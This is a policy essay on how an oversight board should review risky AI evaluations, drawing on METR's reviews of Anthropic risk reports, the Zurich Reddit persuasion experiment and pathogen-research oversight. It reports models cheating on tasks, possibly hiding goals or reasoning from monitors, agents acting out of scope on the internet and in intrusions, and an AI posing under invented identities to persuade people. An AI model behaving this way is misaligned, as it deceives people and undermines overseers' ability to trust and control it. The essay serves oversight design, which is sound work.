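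The next review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examined the risk that a model could carry out research without people, in AI or in a field such as weapons. The last two reviews each covered one section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered models acting against their developer's intentions, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered automated research again.

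| Review | Nonpublic material METR saw | Dates | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, one staff interview | 20 August to 26 October | Risk low, but Anthropic too confident that it would notice hidden goals |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | 11 February to 4 March | Risk very low, but several supporting claims weak |
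| May 2026, automated research | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results | 6 March to 27 April | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal risk report only | Published 20 October | Risk low, methodology open to question |
| November 2026, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | 11 weeks | Risk low, but an early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |

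The description of the October 2026 verdict follows Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and the 11-week figure comes from Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time, but twice it relied on evidence that a board would not have. In March it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May it said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only had the evidence in the original report. A board that reviews a test before it runs has no record of that test, so it might be right to reject an argument that METR could accept with reservations.

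### What METR learned by asking for more

For the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, which METR called an assurance checklist. It included whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and whether the model had ever been seen underperforming on purpose. METR had tried such a checklist earlier with OpenAI's GPT-5 and reported in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers increased its confidence in its results.

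METR asked Anthropic whether training had pushed Opus 4 to make the reasoning it writes before answering look harmless. Anthropic first replied that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR's main objection concerned Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR answered that hiding a bad goal may not be a complex task, because training could teach a model to leave certain thoughts out of its written reasoning, much as a person acts on instinct. A model might also learn to recognise a test without writing that it had. METR still thought this unlikely to matter much in a model as limited as Opus 4. It also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of poisoning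 training data or sabotaging safety research. METR thought current systems might already manage such sabotage if a company took no precautions.

By March 2026, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic's tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, which made METR suspect that they had missed other things. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from those tests. It also saw very little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself, and the main evidence for one was a survey of 16 employees.

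That survey is a good reason to show reviewers the raw material. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. As Anthropic's public documents already disclosed, five had originally answered otherwise. Anthropic had contacted them to clarify, and METR wrote in its March review that all five then changed their answers. During the next review, METR received more details and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) therefore objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR had repeated that mistake two months earlier because it had seen only the summary.

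Once METR had the survey questions, it found a bigger problem with the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at zero. Even 16 unanimous answers could not have shown that the chance was very low. Anthropic had also told staff at the top of the survey that their answers would be a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level. METR thought this might tempt some of them to understate the model's abilities.

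Extra evidence sometimes helped Anthropic. METR dropped one complaint after Anthropic explained privately why Opus 4.6 refused fewer safety-research tasks than earlier models. Anthropic also disclosed that an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. That made METR slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors elsewhere in the report. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the original and revised reports, so readers can see which of its objections Anthropic had addressed.

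In 2025 METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model. It had permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it finished. That employee's account did not substantially contradict the answers. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

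### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments

METR's review of gpt-oss came closer to an oversight board's work, because METR was reviewing a risky test. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to estimate the worst that somebody could do with it. METR recommended changes to these experiments, and on 23 October 2025 it published details of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

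A company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and anybody with the skill can train away the model's refusals. Testing the worst case before release is therefore unusually valuable.

A reviewer of such an experiment may recommend better training data or stronger tools to make the estimate more trustworthy, but the same changes make the fine-tuned copy more dangerous if somebody steals it. A board would therefore have to ask who can access the copy, when the evaluator will delete it, and how much of the fine-tuning method the evaluator plans to publish. The board should also record each recommendation, the evaluator's response, and the reason for any refusal. A count of accepted recommendations would be a poor substitute, since an evaluator could accept ten wording changes and refuse the one change that would have kept the model off the internet.

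### A minimum file for the board

These reviews, and the incidents of July 2026, suggest six things that a board should have before it decides. How they compare with what evaluators themselves receive is easiest to describe with the access levels that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed:

- AL1 is *black-box* access, in which the evaluator can query the model and read its outputs, with minimal information about it.
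- AL2 is *grey-box* access, which adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information.
- AL3 is *white-box* access, which includes the model's full internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it, with comprehensive information.

Charnock and colleagues believe that the three levels match the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. Their levels describe what a developer gives an evaluator. The last column below adapts them, only roughly, to what an evaluator gives a board.

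| Item in the file | What it should contain | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | Exact instructions to the agent, tools, length and number of runs, safeguards switched off | AL2 information |
| Sandbox configuration | Actual network settings, every permitted connection, dated results of connection tests | AL3 information |
| Past incidents and near-misses | Everything from similar tests, including what staff caught in time | AL3 information |
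| Sample transcripts | Complete runs with the model's written reasoning, some of them chosen by the board | AL1 model access |
| Dissenting staff views | Internal reviews and objections in the objectors' own words | None |
| Private channel to staff | Interviews that managers neither attend nor arrange | None |

A board needs detailed information much more than it needs access to the model. It can learn most of what it needs to know about the model's behaviour from transcripts, and has no reason to hold a copy of the model that it could fine-tune or lose. Charnock and colleagues treat model access, information and time separately, so a board could have AL1 model access and AL3 information.

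The evaluator can't supply all of this if the developer has told it little. For example, an evaluator with black-box access doesn't know whether training has made the model's written reasoning less trustworthy. In that case, the board should ask the developer to complete an assurance checklist of its own and attach the answers to the file.

The protocol has to include exact wording because small details can change the result, as they did in Anthropic's survey and in the faulty instructions that AISI gave its agents. Reviewers need more than a written description of the sandbox, since the description of the Irregular environments was wrong about the most important fact.

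Near-misses are easy to leave out because nobody was hurt. In 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and share the records with reviewers, since a company's claim that it found nothing concerning is more convincing if it has looked carefully. Anthropic's experience supports this, since it later raised one of its earlier risk ratings after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed at the time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report.

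Gathering material for reviewers can itself uncover problems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search for intrusions by Claude relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

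The board should choose some transcripts at random, because an evaluator that picks them all may choose well-behaved runs without meaning to mislead anyone. In AISI's July exercise, ten of the 122 runs contained out-of-scope actions on the live internet. A board member who read ten runs at random would have had about a 41% chance of seeing none of those ten, and one who read 30 would have had about a 5% chance. For a test that hasn't started, the transcripts would have to come from trial runs on a closed network or from earlier tests of the same model.

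The last two items are the hardest to obtain. Anthropic was unusually open in giving METR the internal reviews by its Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also openly asked for interview volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. But volunteers may be happier with the company than the rest of the staff. The board should choose interviewees itself from a full list of those who worked on the test, and include whoever set up the network. It should ask each person what they would change if the decision were theirs, because people who wouldn't file a formal complaint may still answer that question.

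A board also needs enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the longest period in their scheme is more than 20 working days. METR took two weeks to draft its first review of the Opus 4.6 report and sent the revised version a week later. Since that review relied mainly on documents and written answers, three weeks looks like a sensible minimum for a new kind of test, with less time for repeating a test the board already knows.

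### Secrecy and the right to speak

A complete file would be valuable to an attacker or a competitor. The usual safeguard is a non-disclosure agreement, but it can also stop a reviewer from warning anyone.

METR has described its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots that nobody should call audits. METR ran all of them under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the responsibility to report its findings to anyone outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would affect the release of a model.

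The terms have improved since then, though unevenly. In 2025 Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes. METR informally understood that the company was checking for leaks and would not interfere with conclusions. In March and May 2026 Anthropic had a general veto over publication, but METR could say publicly that it was carrying out a review. This gave METR some protection, because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. Anthropic still held a veto over the October 2026 review but did not use it. METR had stronger terms for a separate project, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), because its agreements with the companies gave them no right to approve the industry-wide report. However, METR said that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

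Until late 2026 the redactions did little damage. Anthropic removed small passages about matters such as how it trained its models from the 2025 report, and METR thought Anthropic had struck a reasonable balance. The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR said the hidden passages had little influence on its conclusions. METR also reworded one of its own minor criticisms because the original wording would have revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained the model.

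For their November 2026 work, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. METR could say which conclusions depended on redacted findings. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that the redacted findings included some of those that had most informed its view of the risk. In a German translation of its report at uncutnews.ch, METR adds that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

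McCandlish's reason is hard to dismiss, since a faster race between companies could itself be dangerous. But although METR had far better access in November 2026 than in 2025, its readers could check less of what it found. Fuller access helps the reviewer reach the right answer but doesn't help outsiders tell whether it has, which is a problem for anyone who already doubts the reviewer's independence.

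A board for evaluations could work under a narrow agreement that lets the evaluator and developer remove specific secrets from its published opinion but not veto the opinion. Each removal would be visible and come with a stated reason. Members could always publish their conclusion, say whether it depended on hidden material, and name any part of the file they had requested but not received. These disclosures would not reveal how to carry out an attack.

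The agreement has to include the developer because much of the sensitive material belongs to it. An evaluator that has promised to keep a developer's secrets may be unable to show them to its own board. The evaluator should therefore name the board as a permitted reader in its contract with the developer before it designs the test. Otherwise the board might not learn of the restriction until it receives an incomplete file.

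Each additional reader increases the chance of a leak. In the invented fine-tuning test from earlier, a leaked method would cause £10 million of damage. If each of seven members added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a leak, the review would add £70,000 to the expected cost, about 12% of the test's £600,000 net benefit. If only the two technical members read the method, the review would add £20,000. The others could still see everything about the network, the incidents and the people at risk.

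Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, including reading rooms on the company's premises, temporary accounts that expire, and logs of who opened which file. A reading room works well for exploit code or a laboratory method, which board members need to examine but not keep. It works less well for a network configuration, which a specialist may want to spend several days checking with their own tools.

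### The expertise each kind of test requires

Reviewers need enough expertise to interpret what they are shown. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields, but it wanted Anthropic to argue for this explicitly. METR said it did not investigate the point deeply because it lacked the relevant expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A board of seven will have such gaps too if METR does.

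The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, recommends combining technical skill in AI with knowledge of the particular risk. Its report, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), gives the example of capture-the-flag exercises, which may measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real network. A biology test may measure general knowledge of microbiology but provide little evidence of whether somebody could make a weapon. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic similarly recommends that measurement specialists work with subject experts when they design a test.

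A board needs the same mixture, along with people who know how each kind of test can hurt somebody.

| Test | Expertise needed | A question it would help the board ask |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on networks), cloud and network engineering, response to real intrusions, open-source software | If the agent can download tools, can it also upload files? |
| Biology | Laboratory work with the organism concerned, biosafety, biosecurity, design of trials | Could a participant repeat these steps with a dangerous organism? |
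| Persuasion | Experimental psychology, research ethics, clinical care, fraud or political campaigning | What will participants still believe a month later? |

For a cyber test, the most useful reviewer may be an engineer who can read a firewall's settings and find an open connection, even without knowing much about AI. A biology test needs a reviewer who has done the laboratory work and can tell whether harmless substitute materials remove the danger or whether participants still learn the difficult part. It also needs a statistician to check whether the trial is likely to detect an effect.

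The participants in a persuasion test are its target, so a successful model changes what they think or gets them to do something. The test can still look like the safest of the three because nothing leaves the conversation. A psychologist can judge whether an explanation afterwards will undo the effect, and a clinician can say who should not take part. The board also needs someone who knows how real scammers work, because people often give in over many messages. Ryan reports a similar point from Anthropic, that safety tests in general can miss risks that build up gradually if they use only a single prompt. Allowing long conversations therefore makes a persuasion test more realistic, but also harder on the participants.

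The board proposed in the previous section has three voting members who understand computers or security, but it does not require any member to know biology or psychology. It could keep a list of non-voting outside specialists to advise on particular tests. The chair should not hold a vote until at least one specialist in the subject has read the full protocol and answered the members' questions, even when that delays the test.

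## What the board can do when it disagrees

After members have read the file and heard from the specialists, most of them may still think that a test should not run, or should run only with changes. If the evaluator wants to go ahead anyway, the outcome depends on the board's powers. There are four main ones:

- *Private advice*: the board tells the evaluator what it thinks, and nobody else hears.
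- *Public criticism*: the board may also publish its objections, as ARC Evals' committee could.
- *A duty to answer*: the evaluator must reply in writing to each objection before the test starts.
- *A veto*: the test cannot run without the board's approval.

The delays in this table are rough estimates for a board that already has a complete file.

| Power | What gives it force | How an evaluator gets round it | Cost in delay and lost testing |
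|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The evaluator's respect for the board | Thanks the board and carries on | A few days |
| Public criticism | Damage to the evaluator's reputation, and so to its funding and access | Tells the board too late, or waits for attention to fade | Little delay, but evaluators may avoid useful tests that look bad |
| Duty to answer | A record that people will read if something goes wrong | Replies without dealing with the objection | About a week |
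| Veto | Loss of permission, money or access to the model | Keeps the test off the board's list, or runs it elsewhere | Weeks or months, and some good tests never run |

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A study of AI persuasion shows how little private advice can achieve. In April 2024, a researcher at the University of Zurich submitted plans for four studies to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. In one, AI would argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to persuade them otherwise.

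The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. A university spokesperson listed this advice in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* and added that such assessments are recommendations and "not legally binding".

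The researchers went ahead without telling the participants or the moderators, although the forum bans undisclosed AI content. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their accounts posted 1,532 AI-written comments, later analysed in *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026). For some comments, a second model first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. In its instructions, which 404 Media reprinted, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

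The software posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed found first-person claims to a social, professional or personal identity in 657 comments, or 43%. The researchers said they had checked every comment by hand to make sure it was harmless, so they evidently approved these invented identities.

The forum's moderators say in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, but the researchers switched to personalised arguments during the experiment without consulting it first. The researchers had also mentioned a rule that let them apply for a group of studies before settling the details of each. If the moderators are right, the committee advised on a rather different study from the one that ran.

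The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to oppose publication. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, and its ethics committee promised the moderators stricter scrutiny in future. But according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university also replied that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. On 26 April the moderators made the affair public by telling the forum's members. Within days, Reddit's chief lawyer announced formal legal demands and the researchers decided not to publish, a result the private complaint had not achieved.

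The university also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study, and that nobody at the university during the study was involved. Yet the researchers had told the moderators that the university's review board had approved the study, and quoted an approval number. They were able to use the review board's name without following its advice. An oversight board can prevent this by forbidding evaluators to mention its review unless they also publish its conclusion.

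The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. They had a point, because people who know they are in an experiment may argue differently from people on a public forum. But other researchers have learned a lot about AI persuasion with participants' consent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which everyone agreed to take part but nobody knew whether their partner was a person or a machine. An Oxford ethics committee and a research assurance board at AISI approved those experiments and an earlier set, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025).

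Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that she would have required the moderators' authorisation and a debriefing that let participants withdraw their data. She admitted that she might not have predicted that the AI would pretend to be a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. But the moderators say they would have refused, so requiring their authorisation would have stopped the study even if no one had predicted this.

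Because the researchers ignored the advice, they also never formally published their results. Their draft had reported that the AI was three to six times as successful as humans at changing minds.

### The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that someone could misuse. Its advice isn't binding either, but scientists around the world followed its best-known case.

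In autumn 2011 the board reviewed two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that is highly dangerous to people who catch it. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. They had submitted the papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

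The board first recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would help someone make the virus. It wanted scientists with a legitimate need to receive those details privately. But experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). The authors then supplied more data and revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March.

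NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the members unanimously recommended full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications. They also wanted him to leave out any additional information that would help somebody build a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread between mammals through the air.

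The majority and the minority disagreed about the facts as well as about how much risk to accept. The majority thought Fouchier's mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne. The minority thought his altered viruses seemed as pathogenic as the original, and that somebody could misuse the paper soon. The majority expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority replied that existing surveillance could not detect such a virus before it spread, so most of the benefit was further off. Because the board published both sets of reasons and not just the 12 to 6 vote, an outside virologist could see which factual question to investigate.

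One of the six, Michael Osterholm, also objected to how the meeting was run. In a leaked letter he alleged that government officials had picked the agenda and speakers to get the board to reverse itself, and that the decision "just kicked the can down the road". New data from the researchers and a classified security briefing could also explain the reversal, more innocently. The published report doesn't show which mattered more. A simple precaution for an evaluation board is to let the chair choose the speakers and to give members who object the same time as the evaluator.

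The board's advice had an effect even though the journals were free to publish. Neither paper had appeared by the end of March, more than three months after the first recommendation. After the board changed its mind, both papers came out within three months.

But the scientists had already made the viruses by the time the board first saw the papers. Its advice could affect what readers learned about the method, but could no longer prevent a laboratory accident during the experiments. It was also too late to hide that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. The members wrote that reviewers should identify such research early, not when a manuscript is ready for publication. An AI evaluation board is in the same position if it first hears of a hacking test when the evaluator drafts its report. It can recommend cuts to the report, but it can't undo anything the agent did to a stranger's computer.

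### What a written answer adds

In Zurich, the committee asked the researchers to justify their approach better. They gave their justification only after the experiment, when they told the moderators that the subject's importance made the study crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules". If they had been obliged to answer the committee before starting, it would have learned in 2024 that they intended to break the forum's rules, and it could have warned the moderators or withdrawn its support.

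The duty also protects an evaluator that has good reasons. For example, a board may object to internet access because it misunderstood the protocol, and the evaluator can explain that the agent can reach only three approved sites.

Evaluators can evade the duty to answer objections by giving empty replies, such as "we take this concern seriously and will keep it under review". The board should therefore judge whether each reply addresses the objection, and the test should not start until every objection has a reply that does. The reply need not persuade the board, because requiring that would give the board a veto. If the objection is "nobody is watching the agent overnight", an adequate reply might be "the agent will not run overnight" or "we accept the risk, for the following reason".

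Someone has to enforce a duty of this kind, and an evaluator's funder is well placed to do so. *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* (Wolinetz, 2024) gives an example from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where Carrie Wolinetz helped run US research oversight. The NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering are not regulations, but the agency makes them a condition of its grants. Institutions comply strictly, since they could lose their funding. A foundation that pays for AI evaluations could similarly require evaluators to answer the board in writing as a condition of funding.

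### US review of pathogen research before funding

From 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed proposed research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before it began. These are germs that could cause a pandemic and that scientists have made more transmissible or more deadly. A funding agency had to refer a proposal to HHS if the research was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen. HHS then gave the agency a nonbinding recommendation on whether to fund the research.

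By January 2023, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had reviewed three proposals, all referred by the NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Few laboratories do this kind of research, so three may have been the right number, but it may also have been far too low. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the department could not be sure. The auditors said the phrase "reasonably anticipated" allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) also found it unclear how the department reviewed and approved the proposals it received.

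According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, the auditors asked the department to define the phrase and to publish more about who reviews proposals and how. Three years later, in *High Risk Research* (2026), GAO again asked for more public information, this time on how the department assesses and reduces risk. An agency can evidently face public criticism for years without fully addressing it.

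The definition of a dangerous pathogen was also a problem. In January 2023 the NSABB warned that a focus on germs that are both highly transmissible and highly virulent could miss some risky research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. Wolinetz described the same difficulty with an older policy on dual-use research, which could be used for benefit or harm. Experts could not agree on a definition that would cover dangerous studies without also covering too many harmless ones. The government settled on a list of 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment. The list was easy to apply, but researchers working with any other agent could ignore the policy.

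Wolinetz also thought this policy had done some good without stopping experiments, which it was never meant to do. Filling in the assessment made researchers pause and consider how others might misuse their work. She helped build the system, so she may judge it generously, but the effect is plausible, and a similar assessment would take an AI evaluator little effort.

### The July 2026 policy

In 2024 the US government combined its rules on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens in a single policy. In May 2025, just as that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federally funded research that could be dangerous gain-of-function work and calling for a replacement policy. The government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026.

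The policy prohibits federal funding for *dangerous gain-of-function research*. This is work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by foreign institutions or people of concern.

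*Potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, which might produce one of the seven outcomes, can receive funding if an outside review confirms that it doesn't meet the stricter definition. Other risky research abroad can go ahead after an assessment of the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work. Purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, remains allowed unless it involves an entity of concern. The prohibition therefore usually wouldn't cover an AI evaluation in which a model designs a virus that nobody makes.

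| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Lead researcher | States in writing whether the project falls into either gain-of-function category |
| Research institution | Certifies that statement, and sets up a review group of at least five experts without conflicts of interest |
| Institution's review group | Writes the risk-benefit assessment and safety plan with the researcher, then checks at least once a year that the researcher follows the plan |
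| Independent third-party review body | Makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days, and may audit up to 25% of negative statements each year |
| Federal funding agency | Checks the researchers' statements for every proposal it is considering, and decides whether to fund |

A researcher or institution that makes a false statement can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding. This penalty is much stronger than anything in the 2017 framework as the auditors described it. But the outside body still only makes recommendations. Any project that falls within the definition is prohibited outright, so no board weighs its benefits. Apollo Research's promise never to train a model for catastrophically dangerous behaviour works the same way.

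The institution's review group has an awkward role because it helps the researcher write the case and later polices it. An AI evaluation board should ask questions about a risk-benefit case but leave the writing to the evaluator, because members who have drafted part of an argument will find it harder to see its flaws.

A general stop can last a long time. The suspension remains in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and set up the new reviews, and the guidance is due in January 2027, about 20 months after the executive order. Because the suspension is a blanket one, it stops projects that may be valuable as well as those that may be dangerous.

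### Who decides what the board sees

Under the 2017 framework, a funding agency did not refer a proposal if it saw no problem. The new policy has more people checking, but the researcher seeking funding still makes the first judgement. The policy allows the outside body to randomly audit up to 25% of negative statements but does not require it to, so a false statement has at most a one-in-four chance of being selected.

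ARC Evals' charter did not specify who would choose which plans its committee reviewed. If the evaluator chooses, even a board with a veto can stop only the tests that the evaluator already considers worrying. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, so its staff might never have referred the July exercise to a board.

A better rule would make referral depend on facts that take little judgement to establish. A test would go to the board if the agent can reach the open internet, if staff have switched off safeguards, if anyone trains a model to be better at something dangerous, or if the agent may talk to people who haven't agreed to take part. The July exercise met at least two of these conditions, and the Zurich experiment met the last one.

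Any such list will have gaps, as the list of 15 agents did. The evaluator should therefore also send the board a short description of every planned test, even those that meet none of the conditions, and let any member require a review. For an evaluator that runs 40 tests a year, this means writing only 40 paragraphs, and it removes the excuse that nobody realised a test was risky.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

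OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had addressed the committee's safety concerns, a power close to a veto. The committee is made up of members of OpenAI's own board of directors and oversees releases, so this power does not amount to independent review of dangerous tests.

Little is public about how the committee uses the power. In November 2025 its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

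A veto can work even if the committee never uses it, because staff may fix a problem when they know the committee would otherwise object. But a committee that approves everything without much thought would also never use its veto, and outsiders can't tell which is happening if the proceedings are secret. An evaluation board should publish at least how many tests it considered, approved unchanged, approved with conditions and refused. The new US review body for pathogen research must report publicly on its recommendations every year, although it may leave out sensitive details.

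### Whether a board should have a veto

The main reason to give the board a veto is that evaluators tend to ignore advice when they face a deadline. Suppose an evaluator has a model for 14 days before its release, and on the fifth day the board objects that the network is open. Closing it would take a week, which is half of the testing time. The evaluator can ignore the advice, probably without consequence, since most runs cause no trouble. If the board has a veto, the evaluator knows in advance that an open network won't pass and has a reason to close it before the model arrives.

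AISI's July exercise suggests that this is a real problem. The list of approved websites was already delayed, and advice to finish it could easily have been delayed too.

However, a cautious board may block tests that would have revealed a danger. Its members are likely to be blamed far more for approving tests than for refusing them. If they approve a test and the agent attacks a hospital, people will ask why they allowed it. If they refuse a test that would have shown that a model can attack hospitals, the developer may release the model, and nobody will connect the later damage with the board. Even members with no stake in the project therefore have a personal reason to refuse.

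The invented fine-tuning test from earlier lets us compare the two errors. The test had a net benefit of £600,000 if the chance of an incident was 1%, but a net cost of £1.2 million if the chance was 10%. Suppose evaluators propose 100 such tests, of which 90 are good (a 1% chance) and 10 are bad (a 10% chance), and nobody knows for certain which are which.

| Arrangement | Good tests run | Bad tests run | Total net benefit |
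|---|---|---|---|
| No board | 90 | 10 | £42.0 million |
| Veto, board blocks 9 good and 8 bad tests | 81 | 2 | £46.2 million |
| Veto, board blocks 27 good and 9 bad tests | 63 | 1 | £36.6 million |
| Same cautious board, but the evaluator overrides 20 wrong and 3 right objections | 83 | 4 | £45.0 million |

The more cautious board stops one more bad test than the other but is worse than having no board. Blocking a bad test saves twice as much as blocking a good one loses, so a board that blocks eight bad tests does net harm if it also blocks more than 16 good ones. These figures exclude delay and catastrophes. A single bad test that could cause £1 billion of damage would justify the more cautious board.

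Delay may matter more than refusal. The US review body for pathogen research aims to finish a review in 90 days, or 30 if it is expedited. Outside evaluators often get less than 30 days' notice before a release, so either timetable would block the test even if no one voted against it. A board with a veto therefore needs its own deadline. If it misses the deadline, the evaluator should be able to run a reduced version of the test on a closed network.

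A veto can also lead researchers to run a test elsewhere. According to the university in Zurich, the lead researcher began the experiment only after leaving its staff, so a binding decision by its ethics committee might have had no more effect than its advice. A veto is harder to escape if it covers something the test needs. For AI evaluations that is usually the model, so a developer could agree to switch off safeguards only for tests the board has approved. But a developer that dislikes a test could then use the board's delays as an excuse to withhold access. The agreement should therefore also require the developer to give access once the board approves.

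### Proceeding over an objection

A compromise is to let the evaluator overrule the board only if it publishes its reasons. In the table, this recovers most of what the cautious board would have lost, assuming the evaluator overrides wrong objections much more often than right ones. If it overrode every objection, the review would achieve nothing and the total would fall back to £42 million.

Having to publish its reasons is supposed to make the evaluator selective about when it goes against the board. On 24 July, AISI would have had to write that it was giving agents open internet access without dedicated monitoring, and that it had put off a list of approved sites to build harder ranges. Such a reason can seem adequate in a planning meeting but looks weak in print. A director who had to sign that statement might well have found the staff to finish the list.

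The evaluator should publish the board's objections alongside its own answers before the test, while people can still protest. This is impossible for some tests. Announcing the Zurich experiment on r/changemyview would have spoiled it, and disclosing a weakness in a sandbox would help an attacker. The evaluator could instead file the signed reasons with its main funder before the test, so that the funder has time to intervene, and publish them afterwards with any redactions marked.

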